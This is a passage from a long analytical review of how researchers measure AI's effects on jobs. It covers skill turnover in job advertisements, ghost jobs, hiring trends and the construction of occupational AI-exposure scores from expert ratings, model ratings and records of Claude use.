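The true effect is probably larger, because AI can change which skills appear as well as how many. One employer in the experiment wanted an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in certain business media. The AI draft listed Excel, experience with large data sets, research skills, attention to detail and time management. AI drafts can also replace specific skills with vague ones. MIT Sloan describes an employer who would have asked for a programmer with four years' experience who knows Python and Julia, but whose AI draft describes an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering. If many employers accepted such drafts, demand for Python and Julia would seem to fall and demand for vague personal qualities would seem to rise. Many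 people expect AI to change programming jobs in this way, so it would be easy to mistake a change in how advertisements are written for a change in the jobs themselves.

The number of skills detected in an advertisement depends on its wording. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* that standard software finds three skills in "proficiency in Python and R for data analysis" but only one if the employer writes "relevant software" instead of naming the languages. They built a classifier that also recognises implied skills and applied it to 14 million advertisements by Chinese listed firms from 2018 to 2022. Firms with more AI patents listed more skills and used fewer vague phrases. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI helps firms understand and state what they need. If they are right, measured skill turnover can also rise because employers describe the same work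 better.

MIT Sloan found no definitive figure for how many employers now use AI to write job advertisements, though anecdotes suggest that it is common. Most employers presumably switch once, which would cause a temporary burst of turnover in the skills that advertisements list. That burst would come in the years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the period in which researchers are looking for AI's effect on work.

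### Advertisements for jobs nobody means to fill

Employers also advertise "ghost jobs", which they have no immediate plan to fill. Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, suggests that they do so to keep a supply of candidates for hard-to-fill posts, to learn what salaries people expect, or to make the recruitment department look busy. An extra advertisement costs almost nothing. Ng cites a company owner who paid a recruitment site $400 a month for three listings but needed only one employee, so the other two cost nothing extra.

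Ng estimates that up to 21% of advertisements may be ghost jobs, based on 269,347 Glassdoor reviews of job interviews. ChatGPT sorted some of the reviews by whether they suggested a ghost job, and Ng trained a smaller language model on the results to sort the rest. The evidence is indirect. One review that Ng takes as a sign of a ghost job describes a slow process in which nobody asked about the applicant's competence or mentioned pay, but a badly run search for a real employee might look the same.

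The hiring software company Greenhouse can track what happens to the advertisements on its own platform. It classed 18–22% of them as ghost jobs in figures that Fortune (2025) reported, and about 19% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Allwork.Space's *Nearly 1 In 5 Job Ads May Be Fake “Ghost Jobs”* (2026). The share shows little sign of growth, which makes turnover scores more reliable because a constant share of ghost jobs distorts both years of a comparison in much the same way.

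If ghost jobs, which employers advertise without intending to fill, become a larger share of advertisements, demand for a skill could appear to grow when it has not. Suppose that half of all ghost advertisements ask for machine learning but only 10% of sincere ones do. If ghost jobs grow from 10% to 20% of the total, the share of advertisements asking for machine learning rises from 14% to 18%, though no employer needs it more than before. Ghost jobs can also hide changes in the skills employers need, if an employer leaves the same text online for years.

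Since January 2026, employers in Ontario with at least 25 staff have had to state whether they are actively filling a vacancy, a rule Fortune (2025) reported before it took effect. Researchers could use these statements to exclude ghost jobs, if employers are honest.

### Mentions of AI

Reports on AI and job advertisements often confuse the share of advertisements that mention AI, how fast the other skills in them change, and the total number of advertisements. These measures can move in opposite directions. At the end of June 2026, a record 9.4% of British advertisements on Indeed mentioned AI, up from about 2% in 2023, according to The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges*. Meanwhile, the total number of advertisements fell 11% between January and mid-July. In the United States, 4.2% of advertisements mentioned AI in December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring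 Lab (2026).

The job site Indeed searches for keywords such as "machine learning", "large language models" and "ChatGPT", which an advertisement can contain without asking for any AI skill. In Ontario, the share mentioning AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026, mostly because the province began requiring employers to disclose their use of AI in recruitment, according to HR Reporter's *Ontario*. In an earlier analysis of advertisements that mention AI, Indeed Hiring Lab found that 13.6% were about AI recruiting tools, and that others came from haulage firms that use AI to match lorries with loads.

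The share of advertisements that mention AI can also rise because other advertisements disappear. In British marketing, advertisements that mention AI stand at 341 on Indeed's index, while all marketing advertisements have dropped to 52. If both indices started from 100 on the same date, the share has grown more than sixfold, but it would have nearly doubled even if the number of advertisements mentioning AI had stayed the same.

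Counts of job advertisements that mention AI miss firms that use it without saying so in their advertisements. Liu and Webber report that 5.5% of US firms advertised for AI skills in 2025, while about 10% of businesses in a Census Bureau survey said they used AI to produce goods or services. Mentions of AI are also concentrated among large firms. Indeed Hiring Lab found that half of the top 1% of advertisers had mentioned AI in at least one advertisement, compared with almost 6% of all firms.

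If each British advertisement that mentions AI counted as naming one AI skill, the increase in AI mentions since 2023 would add only about 0.07 to a typical occupation's score. Any large effect of AI on skill turnover therefore has to come from the other skills listed.

### Did other skills change faster after ChatGPT?

A good test would measure skill turnover over equal periods before and after ChatGPT, with at least one period before the pandemic. It would also have to account for the economy, which can change the skills employers list because they become pickier when workers are plentiful. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Modestino and others, which found that US firms raised their education and experience requirements during the Great Recession.

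Interest rates can have a similar effect by changing who is hiring. Suppose start-ups and banks each post half of all advertisements for programmers, with start-ups asking for Python and banks for COBOL. If higher rates lead start-ups to halve their hiring, Python's share falls from 50% to 33% and COBOL's rises from 50% to 67%. The occupation scores 0.33, although no employer has changed its requirements.

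Lee and colleagues' study, whose data include 15.3 million advertisements, doesn't pass this test. They found that 34% of the 25 most distinctive skills for each US role changed between 2020–2022 and 2023–2025. They have no earlier pair of periods to compare this with, so they can't tell whether it is fast, and they acknowledge that some of the change may be a return to normal after the pandemic. They also report faster change in Singapore, where 39% of distinctive skills changed, but Singapore is a much smaller labour market, and they divided its advertisements into 24 groups by role, industry and experience. Chance alone makes small samples look changeable, as in the invented example with 100 advertisements.

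*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* offers a better way to separate changes in jobs from changes in hiring. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to extract the tasks described in each of 9.4 million US advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a second model to assess whether generative AI could at least halve the time each task takes. The average exposure of advertised jobs to generative AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

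They then grouped the advertisements by occupation, industry and seniority. Exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed kinds of job, or because advertisements for the same kind of job describe tasks that are less exposed. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, the change in the kinds of job advertised explained 52% of the decline and the change in tasks explained 39.5%, with the rest due to the two happening together.

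The 39.5% is the most relevant figure for obsolescence, since it suggests employers stopped asking for some of the work AI can do. A slump in technology hiring can't easily explain it, because Wang and colleagues compare advertisements within the same group. But it may partly reflect a change in who advertises in each group, or AI-drafted text that describes the same tasks differently. Their data begin during the pandemic, so they can't show that employers are rewriting jobs faster than they did in, say, 2015. Exposure was already changing before ChatGPT, which suggests some of the later fall came from the end of the 2021–22 hiring boom.

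Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity?*, found that skill requirements fell in jobs made up of structured mental tasks and rose in jobs where people work together with AI. A turnover score would hardly distinguish the two kinds of job, because it counts rises and falls alike.

*AI and jobs* (2025) examines vacancies on a large Chinese job site for a sudden shift when ChatGPT came out. It reports a move towards jobs requiring skills that complement ChatGPT, such as creativity, problem-solving and research. This design usually distinguishes sudden shifts from slow trends, but China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, only days after ChatGPT's release, and that could easily have changed which firms were hiring. Together, these studies make it likely that some jobs changed after ChatGPT, but they don't establish that skills changed faster than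 before.

### The number of advertisements

Stronger evidence shows that employers now post fewer advertisements for exposed occupations, though researchers disagree about how much of this is due to AI. In September 2026, Dodini and Smith, economists at the Dallas Fed, published a study of Texas, where two-thirds of firms in a May 2026 survey said they used AI. They combined Lightcast's data with a measure of exposure from the AI company Anthropic, based on the tasks for which people use its model Claude. They interpret the measure as the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate, which is nearly 5% for medical records technicians.

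The study compared more and less exposed occupations within the same industry, so that a slump in the technology industry, for example, would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. By the first quarter of 2025, an occupation with 10 percentage points more automatable tasks had lost about 8% of its advertisements relative to a less exposed one, up from 5% at the end of 2023. The same analysis for the whole United States gave similar results.

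These figures could reflect exposed firms closing or new firms starting up with fewer staff. To check, Dodini and Smith followed a fixed group of Texas firms that advertised throughout the period, and measured each firm's exposure from the jobs it advertised before ChatGPT's release. The more exposed firms had cut their advertisements by 5–6% by mid-2024 and by 8–9% by early 2026. This is about as large as the fall across occupations, so existing firms seem to account for most of that fall.

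These firms also shifted towards less automatable jobs. Some of that shift would probably have happened anyway, because a firm that happened to be hiring many programmers before ChatGPT will tend to hire a more ordinary mix later. The overall effect is modest. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced the total number of Texas job advertisements by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

The New York Fed's economists used the same two sources, Lightcast and Anthropic, and reached a different conclusion. They found that advertisements for exposed occupations were already falling relative to those for other occupations before ChatGPT came out, and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. If AI were gradually replacing workers, the gap should have kept growing. Wang and colleagues cite an explanation from Iscenko and Millet (2026). Exposed occupations are concentrated in information, finance and professional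 services, which are sensitive to interest rates, and their advertisements began to decline around the time the Federal Reserve started raising rates sharply in 2022.

Dodini and Smith's comparison within industries deals with part of this objection, and this may be why their gap continues to widen while New York's does not. But a firm short of money may still cut programmers and recruiters before drivers. In a World Bank study of 285 million US advertisements, Liu, Wang and Yu compare occupations that are similarly exposed to AI but differ in how easily it could replace the worker. They report that the more replaceable occupations lost advertisements. This is harder to attribute to interest rates, unless firms also cut the replaceable jobs first in a downturn.

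Liu and Webber found no fall in job advertisements in firms or industries that had adopted AI, using data from September 2023 to November 2025. This conflicts less with the Dallas result than it seems to, because they counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for AI skills, and such firms are often expanding. They also looked at total advertisements, so a firm that replaced ten openings for writers with ten for engineers would show no change. Their data begin almost a year after ChatGPT's release, when part of the fall that Dodini and Smith measured had already happened.

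It is also unclear whether the cuts fall mainly on beginners. Dodini and Smith expect them to, because most online advertisements ask for little experience. But the New York economists found that junior and senior advertisements within highly exposed occupations declined at about the same rate. Advertisements can't show whether young workers are losing jobs, so researchers have turned to payroll records.

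## Exposure scores based on judgements of what AI can do

A study that compares job advertisements in more and less exposed occupations needs an exposure score for each occupation, and its result depends partly on where that score comes from. Dodini and Smith took their scores from records of what people use Claude for. Other researchers ask people, or AI models, to judge what AI could do. These judgements can cover every occupation before any firm has bought a new AI system, so they measure only what the system is capable of. Researchers base them mainly on either the abilities an occupation needs or the tasks it involves.

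### Scores built from abilities

PwC took its method of scoring exposure, which links ten AI applications to O*NET's 52 abilities, from *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021). Where PwC asked its own specialists for the ratings, Felten and colleagues asked an online crowd how closely each application, such as translation or image recognition, relates to each ability, such as inductive reasoning or arm-hand steadiness. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, *A*. An occupation's score is a weighted average of *A* over the abilities:

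score = Σ (*A* × *L* × *I*) / Σ (*L* × *I*)

Here *L* is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and *I* is how important it is, both from O*NET. Suppose there were only two abilities, reading with an exposure of 8 and lifting with an exposure of 2. If reading made up 90% of the total weight for lawyers and 30% for roofers, lawyers would score 7.4 and roofers 3.8.

These scores have no unit. PwC gives lawyers a raw score of 6.85, then rescales all occupations to run from 0 to 1, which puts lawyers at 0.974. As with Lightcast's index of skill change, the rescaled score is not a percentage, so 0.974 doesn't mean that AI could do 97% of lawyers' work. If every rating of AI doubled, the raw scores would double too, but the rescaled scores would not change. Rescaled scores can therefore rank occupations, but they can't show how fast AI is advancing across all of them.

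The scores also depend little on which AI systems exist. After ChatGPT came out, Felten and colleagues recalculated them for language models alone, giving the other nine AI applications a weight of zero. In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors at the top of the list, and university teachers of subjects such as history and law took most of the next places. But the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.979, so the scores probably reflect how much a job relies on mental abilities more than they reflect any particular technology.

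### Scores built from tasks

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), most of whose authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses O*NET's list of 19,265 tasks. For each task, raters judged whether a large language model could cut the time it takes by at least half, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. A task scores 1 if a general chatbot is enough, one half if someone would first have to build more software around the model, and 0 if neither would halve the time. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with tasks that O*NET calls "core" counted twice.

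Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". They set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the raters' estimates.

The claims clerk from the discussion of skill turnover can serve again, this time with three tasks:

| Task | Share of working time | Could AI halve the time? | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | 30% | Yes, with a general chatbot | 1 |
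| Check claims against the firm's records | 50% | Only with further software | ½ |
| Inspect damaged property | 20% | No | 0 |

Weighted by time, the clerk's score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ + 0.2 × 0 = 0.55. Eloundou and colleagues had no data on the share of time each task takes. If O*NET listed the inspections as supplementary and the other two tasks as core, their method would give (2 × 1 + 2 × ½ + 1 × 0) / 5 = 0.60.

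If AI exactly halves the time spent on letters, the clerk saves 15% of the working week, and the further software, once built, would save another 25%. A score of 0.55 does not mean that AI could do 55% of the job or save 55% of the clerk's time.

Eloundou and colleagues collected one set of ratings from people and another from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The human raters were the research team and people who had reviewed language models' answers for OpenAI. They rated part of the list, and GPT-4 rated all of it. The human raters knew AI well but not the jobs. They mostly rated general activities that O*NET attaches to several occupations, often without knowing which ones. For example, "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier and the owner of an online shop, though only the cashier has to hand over banknotes.

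GPT-4 and the human raters agreed for 81% of tasks on whether a chatbot alone would halve the time needed. Each marked only about 15% of tasks as exposed in this way, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. The correlation between their answers was just 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when tasks that need additional software were counted as fully exposed, so the two sources agreed much more on what AI might eventually do than on what it could do at the time.

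The paper estimates that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that 19% have at least half exposed. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) calls these the most widely cited estimates of exposure.

The two kinds of score measure different things. When Eloundou and colleagues tried to predict their scores from several older measures of automation and AI at once, the ability-based score added almost no predictive power.

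### Seven models rate the tasks again

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, produced new ratings for all 18,796 combinations of an occupation and a task in the current O*NET list, and varied their method to see how much the results changed. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from six developers. Mouchel and colleagues kept the question about halving the time, but asked it about an agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and work in ordinary office software with the worker's own login, instead of the chatbot for text and code that raters considered in 2023.

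Each model rated every task twice, once from O*NET's description of the task and the occupation and once with a briefing. The briefing contained up to five relevant passages drawn from about 53,500 news articles and research abstracts, and O*NET's data on working conditions, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussion. It also included instructions to split the task into steps and judge it by the steps that take most of the time.

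Mouchel and colleagues then combined the seven ratings of each task, either as a plain average or with calibration. Calibration gives the models unequal weights, chosen so that the average comes as close as possible to Anthropic's records of the tasks people use Claude for. They call an occupation exposed if its score is above 0.5, and count the Americans who work in such occupations:

| Scores | Average task score | Workers in exposed occupations |
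|---|---|---|
| 2023 scores (GPT-4's ratings) | 0.348 | 36.2 million (27.7%) |
| New, no briefing, no calibration | 0.465 | 69.0 million (52.8%) |
| New, calibration only | 0.377 | 49.9 million (38.2%) |
| New, briefing only | 0.311 | 39.0 million (29.9%) |
| New, briefing and calibration | 0.257 | 30.1 million (23.0%) |

The same seven models, rating the same tasks under the same definition, can therefore put either 30 million or 69 million workers in exposed occupations. The briefing accounts for most of the difference. It may make the ratings more realistic, because models without it rely only on general information about AI. But Mouchel and colleagues added all its parts at once, so they can't tell whether the evidence, the working conditions or the instruction about steps lowered the estimates.

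Calibrating the scores to recorded use of Claude lowers them further, for a reason that has little to do with what AI can do. Only 7.6% of the tasks had any recorded use, so relying on the model with the lowest ratings gives the best match. That model, Alibaba's Qwen3, received 51% of the weight, and two others received none. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the uncalibrated version for describing capability.

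The new ratings are better than the old ones at picking out the tasks for which people use AI. When one task with recorded Claude use and one without are drawn at random, the 2023 scores rank the used task higher about 77% of the time, and the four new versions do so 79–82% of the time. Much of that gain arises because the 2023 scores can take only three values, and it disappears when the new ones are rounded in the same way. The advantage is clearer among the tasks that GPT-4 rated as ones AI could speed up, with or without further software. For these tasks, the 2023 scores do little better than chance (54%), while the new ones reach 64–67%, and most of that gap remains after rounding. The briefing did not improve the ranking, so it mainly changed the level of the ratings.

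Nobody has yet checked the new ratings against the views of people who do the jobs. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), by the same three researchers, reported that when ratings based on evidence disagreed with ratings made without it, human and automatic judges preferred the evidence-based ones over 72% of the time. By November the researchers were setting aside similar comparisons they had run while developing the index, because they had chosen tasks where their own rating had a visible advantage. The seven models are also fairly small and had to judge the abilities of larger systems, which may have made their ratings cautious.

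### How much to count software that nobody has built

All these counts give half credit to tasks that need further software. Eloundou and colleagues chose one half to allow for the investment that such software would take, not because they had measured anything. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of exposed workers with other weights:

| Weight on "needs further software" | 2023 scores | New, briefing only | New, briefing and calibration |
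|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| ¼ | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| ½ | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| ¾ | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Under the 2023 scores, changing the weight alone moves the share of workers counted as exposed from about 4% to 57%. The range is wide partly because GPT-4 put 41% of all tasks in the class the weight applies to. The seven newer models put only 12–24% there, so their counts depend less on the weight.

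The cut-off at 0.5 widens the range further. Between the top and bottom rows, the average exposure of US workers under the 2023 scores rises a little less than fourfold, from 0.146 to 0.557, while the number of exposed workers rises more than thirteenfold. This is because all the workers in an occupation count as exposed once its score passes 0.5. For claims clerks, this happens when the weight passes 0.4.

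The original estimates already varied this widely. In Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings, 3% of workers had over half their tasks exposed to language models alone, and up to 49% did when future software was counted in full. The familiar 19% comes from counting that software at half weight. In the version that *Science* published in 2024, also called *GPTs are GPTs*, the shares of jobs corresponding to the 3% and 49% were 1.8% and just over 46%.

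Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the weight, and they seem to be right. Data can show whether a piece of software exists and perhaps help forecast when somebody will build it, but the weight also depends on whether the score is meant to describe work this year or in ten years. An agency deciding whom to retrain this winter has reason to set the weight near zero, while a ministry deciding what to teach ten-year-olds has reason to set it much higher.

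Fitting the scores to AI use does not settle which weight to choose. Across occupations, the correlation between the 2023 scores and recorded Claude use is highest at a weight of one half, where it is 0.64. For the calibrated new scores it is highest at one quarter, at 0.70, but it stays between 0.65 and 0.70 whatever the weight. Even a sharp peak would only identify the weight that best describes where people already use one company's AI, and a score meant to give early warning needs to differ from present use.

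### Court reporters, paediatricians and paralegals

With the weight at one half, the calibrated scores are at least 0.05 lower than the 2023 scores for 65% of occupations and at least 0.05 higher for 7%. Some of the changes are very large:

| Occupation | 2023 score | New score (briefing and calibration) |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
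| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Exposure scores fell for occupations that depend on physical presence or live conversation, and rose for those that consist mostly of reading, analysing and writing documents. For example, GPT-4 had given half credit to two of lawyers' tasks, presenting a case to a jury and preparing a legal brief. The new models gave no credit to the presentation, since a lawyer has to deliver it in person, and full credit to the brief, because an agent with a browser and a word processor can now do most of the drafting.

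The paediatricians' old score of 0.48 looks too high, since much of it must have been credit for software that would help with work done in an examination room. The fall in the court reporters' score is harder to accept, because speech recognition did not get worse after 2023. Reporters have to follow speech in real time, often in the courtroom, and the new rules treat live, in-person work as a reason for a low score. But that reason holds only while courts want a person to make the record, so the low score reflects the courts' choice rather than a limit of AI.

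People may still use AI for work that scores near zero. Of the 1,288 rated tasks for which people are known to use Claude, 304 count as not exposed in the calibrated version. One is preparing and delivering chemistry lectures, where AI can help with the slides without halving the time that the whole task takes.

Exposure also shifted towards better-paid workers. Among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, the share in exposed occupations fell from 4.7% to 0.5%, while among the highest-paid fifth it rose from 34.2% to 38.4%. Calibration contributed to this because Claude's users do mostly office and technical work. A retraining programme that chose its participants by the calibrated scores would therefore favour well-paid workers.

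### Why a score from 2023 cannot show speed

A fixed score gives each occupation one number. If a study combines these scores with employment figures for 2022 to 2026, all the change over time comes from the employment figures. The study may find that exposed occupations shrank faster, but it can't show whether that happened as AI became able to do more of their work.

Researchers still use the 2023 scores. Lund and colleagues trace the scores through academic, industry and government studies from 2024 to 2026, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026) used GPT-4's ratings as one of its measures of exposure. Eloundou and colleagues had warned that the ratings could change with new models. The 2023 scores for paralegals (0.53) and paediatricians (0.48) are almost equal, but if the newer ratings are even roughly right, the two occupations now differ greatly in exposure.

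Subtracting an old score from a new one doesn't give the speed either. With the weight at one half, the number of exposed workers fell from 36.2 million under the 2023 scores to 30.1 million under the calibrated ones. With the weight at zero, it rose from 5.5 million to 8.6 million. Of the tasks that GPT-4 rated as ones a chatbot alone could speed up, only 35% still get full credit. AI systems didn't lose those abilities in three years, so the lower ratings must come from the change of raters and instructions.

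Other comparisons also show that exposure scores depend on the rater and the wording. Lund and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin and others, who put the 2023 question to three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. One model's average exposure score was 3.6 times another's. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave an average exposure of 0.382 with the paper's own instructions and 0.536 with those from 2023. A researcher who changed both the rater and the wording between two dates could therefore find a trend that came only from those changes.

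To measure how fast exposure changes, researchers must keep the tasks, the question and the raters the same and change only the AI being rated. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025) comes closest to this. Dominski, Boes and Lee split O*NET's tasks into 99,157 smaller ones and had three models rate all of them for four stages of AI: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents. They date the start of wide use at work to March 2023 for chatbots, January 2025 for reasoning models and January 2026 for agents.

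This gives each occupation a series of scores instead of one, so a researcher can check whether jobs or pay in an occupation changed after its own exposure rose. Comparing exposed occupations with the rest is less informative, because the two groups already differed long before ChatGPT. The rise in exposure also correlates with the share of workers in each occupation who say they use AI, which suggests that the ratings are at least partly accurate. But models from 2026 rated the chatbots of 2023 with hindsight, and Dominski and colleagues use the same dates for every occupation, although AI agents may well have reached programmers before insurance clerks.

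Two features of the 2023 scoring would hide some of AI's progress even if the same raters repeated it every year. One is the weight on further software. Suppose that by 2026 an ordinary AI agent can check claims against the firm's records, a task that needed further software in 2023. The clerk's score rises to 0.80 whatever the weight, but it starts from a different level:

| Weight on "needs further software" | Clerk's score in 2023 | Clerk's score in 2026 | Rise |
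|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| ½ | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

With a weight of 1, the clerk's exposure doesn't change, because the 2023 score already counted the software as if it existed. The choice of weight, which can't be settled with data, therefore also determines how fast exposure seems to grow.

The other problem is the threshold, because a task scores 1 once AI can halve the time it takes and still scores 1 when AI can do all of it alone. For obsolescence, the step from a tool that speeds up letter-writing to a system that needs no letter-writer is probably more important than reaching that threshold, but the 2023 scoring doesn't capture that change. Dominski and colleagues avoid this by rating what percentage of the time AI could save and, separately, whether AI could finish the work to a professional standard without a person.

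Mouchel and colleagues can re-estimate their index on a schedule and compare any two dated versions task by task. To save computing, they rate a task again only if the five most relevant passages in their collection have changed. Updates therefore depend on what journalists and academics write about. If AI improved at a task but nobody reported it, the task's score would stay the same.

### What the scores leave out

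None of these scores reflects demand for what workers produce. Suppose a law firm employs ten paralegals to review contracts, and AI halves the time each review takes. If clients order as many reviews as before, the firm needs five paralegals. If lower prices lead clients to order twice as many, it still needs ten, and if they order three times as many, it needs fifteen. The paralegals' exposure score is the same in all three cases.

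The score also leaves out cost, workers' trust in language models and the regulations of each industry, all of which Eloundou and colleagues say will help decide how widely firms use the models. The raters judged whether AI could save time, not whether it would be cheaper than the worker once the firm had paid for the software, the training and the checking of results.

Exposure scores sometimes reflect regulation as well as what AI can do. In 2023, human raters and GPT-4 tended to disagree about tasks where a rule or custom calls for human oversight, presumably because some took the rule into account and others didn't. Mouchel and colleagues' instructions give no credit to tasks held up by an official sign-off that someone must give in person. A low score can therefore mean that AI can't do the work or that the law doesn't allow it to, and a change in the law could suddenly remove that legal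 protection.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, try to put some of these factors into the score. They reduce a task's exposure by 30% if its description contains words such as "certify" or "diagnose", and by 25% for words such as "negotiate". They then multiply by a curve for how quickly firms in each region will adopt AI agents. They acknowledge that the word search misses a good deal. For example, it finds nothing in "Consult with clients after sales or contract signings to resolve problems". The larger problem is that the curve is the same for every task. With the values they chose for the San Francisco area, it raises the exposure of every occupation by about half between 2025 and 2030. They forecast that 93% of the 236 occupations they studied will pass their threshold for moderate risk there by 2030. They considered growth rates from 0.25 to about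 2.1 plausible, and the forecast date follows from the rate they picked, not from a measurement of how fast AI is spreading through those jobs.

The scores also depend on how well a list of tasks describes the work in an occupation. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if the list doesn't represent how people do most of that work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". A list can include drafting a contract clause and phoning a client, but it will probably leave out knowing which clients will read the clause. That kind of tacit knowledge may be what employers pay an experienced worker for.

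Finally, a high score doesn't show whether AI would replace workers or help them. Felten and colleagues make this point about telemarketers, the occupation they found most exposed to language models. Software could listen to a call and suggest what to say next, or it could make the call itself. In the pay equation, suggestions might raise the price of a telemarketer's skill by making each call more likely to end in a sale, or lower it by letting a beginner sell as well as a veteran. Software that makes the calls itself would almost certainly lower it. Records of how people use AI give some evidence of which is happening, because they can show whether a person handed over the whole task or worked through it with the AI's help.

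## Exposure scores based on records of AI use

AI companies keep records of what people ask their models to do. Researchers can count the tasks in these records and repeat the count on newer records, so this is the only exposure measure that can track changes as they happen. The two main examples come from Anthropic, which uses conversations with Claude, and Microsoft, which uses conversations with its assistant Copilot.

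### Matching conversations to tasks

Anthropic's method comes from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025). They took a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 and had Claude pick the O*NET task that best fitted each one. Because O*NET lists so many tasks, they arranged them in a tree, and Claude chose a broad branch, then narrower ones, until it reached a single task. To protect privacy, they counted a task only if at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts matched it.

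Because the match is based on the conversation and not on who is having it, a question about nutrition can match a dietitian's task even when it comes from someone trying to lose weight. The count therefore overstates how much professionals use AI for some tasks.

By this count, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations, at least half in 11%, and at least three quarters in 4%. Physical therapy barely reached a quarter, because the records included research and patient education but no hands-on treatment.

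### From uses to observed exposure

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory turned these matches into a score called observed exposure. Their data also include requests that companies' own software sends to Claude through its programming interface (API).

A task counts only if the records show at least 100 work-related uses and Eloundou and colleagues gave it a score of at least one half in 2023. According to Mouchel and colleagues, 100 uses is about 0.0025% of the traffic, which implies a sample of roughly four million records. A qualifying task gets a weight from 0.5, if all its use is complementary, to 1, if all its use is automating. An occupation's score is the average weight of its tasks, with each task counted in proportion to the share of working time Claude estimates it takes.

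For example, suppose the records contain 1,000 work-related uses for the claims clerk's letters to customers. This task's 2023 score is 1, so it passes both tests. If 60% of the uses are automating and the weight is a simple average, the weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Letters take 30% of the clerk's time, so they add 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to the clerk's exposure score.

| Task | Share of working time | Work-related uses | 2023 score | Weight | Adds to the clerk's score |
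|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write letters to customers | 30% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Check claims against the firm's records | 50% | 90 | ½ | 0 (too few uses) | 0 |
| Inspect damaged property | 20% | 150 | 0 | 0 (2023 score too low) | 0 |

The clerk's observed exposure is 0.24, compared with 0.55 under the 2023 scores. If ten more uses for checking claims were recorded, and all the use for that task was automating, the task would add 0.50 to the clerk's score, raising it to 0.74. A jump in one occupation's score can therefore come from a handful of extra uses among millions.

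The method settles how much credit to give tasks that need additional software, which was one problem with the 2023 scores. Once people use Claude for such a task often enough, the task counts as much as any other, because their use shows that the software exists or that people can manage without it.

### How much of the feasible work people use Claude for

Anthropic found an observed exposure of 33% for computer and mathematical occupations, although 94% of their work was within reach of AI according to the 2023 scores. Programmers scored highest, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers scored 67%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, were in occupations that scored zero.

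The 33% is a weighted score, although Anthropic describes it as the share of tasks that Claude covers. If people used Claude for every feasible task in these occupations but always in a complementary way, the score would still be about half. Some of the gap between 33% and 94% therefore comes from the weights, and the rest from work that people don't yet do with Claude.

A task can also count even if Claude does it badly. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), the January release in the Economic Index series of reports on Claude use, tried to correct for this by estimating the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully. Data entry workers ranked near the top. People used Claude for only two of their nine tasks, but one of these, reading and entering data, takes up most of the day, and Claude usually succeeds at it. Microbiologists ranked lower than expected because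 the records covered half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes most of their time.

These success rates come from Claude's own assessment of the conversations. Even a successful conversation may not save anyone time at work. Anthropic points out, for example, that a conversation matched to a teacher's task of giving a lecture may not reduce the time spent lecturing.

Anthropic checked observed exposure against the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 points lower for each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure, while the 2023 scores alone showed no such relationship. This is weak support for the measure because, as Anthropic notes, the bureau's past projections were little better than extending existing trends.

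### Unemployment and hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory also tested whether exposed workers were losing their jobs. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households that asks unemployed people about their last job. They compared the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to the 30% who had none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT came out, and the small increase could easily be due to chance.

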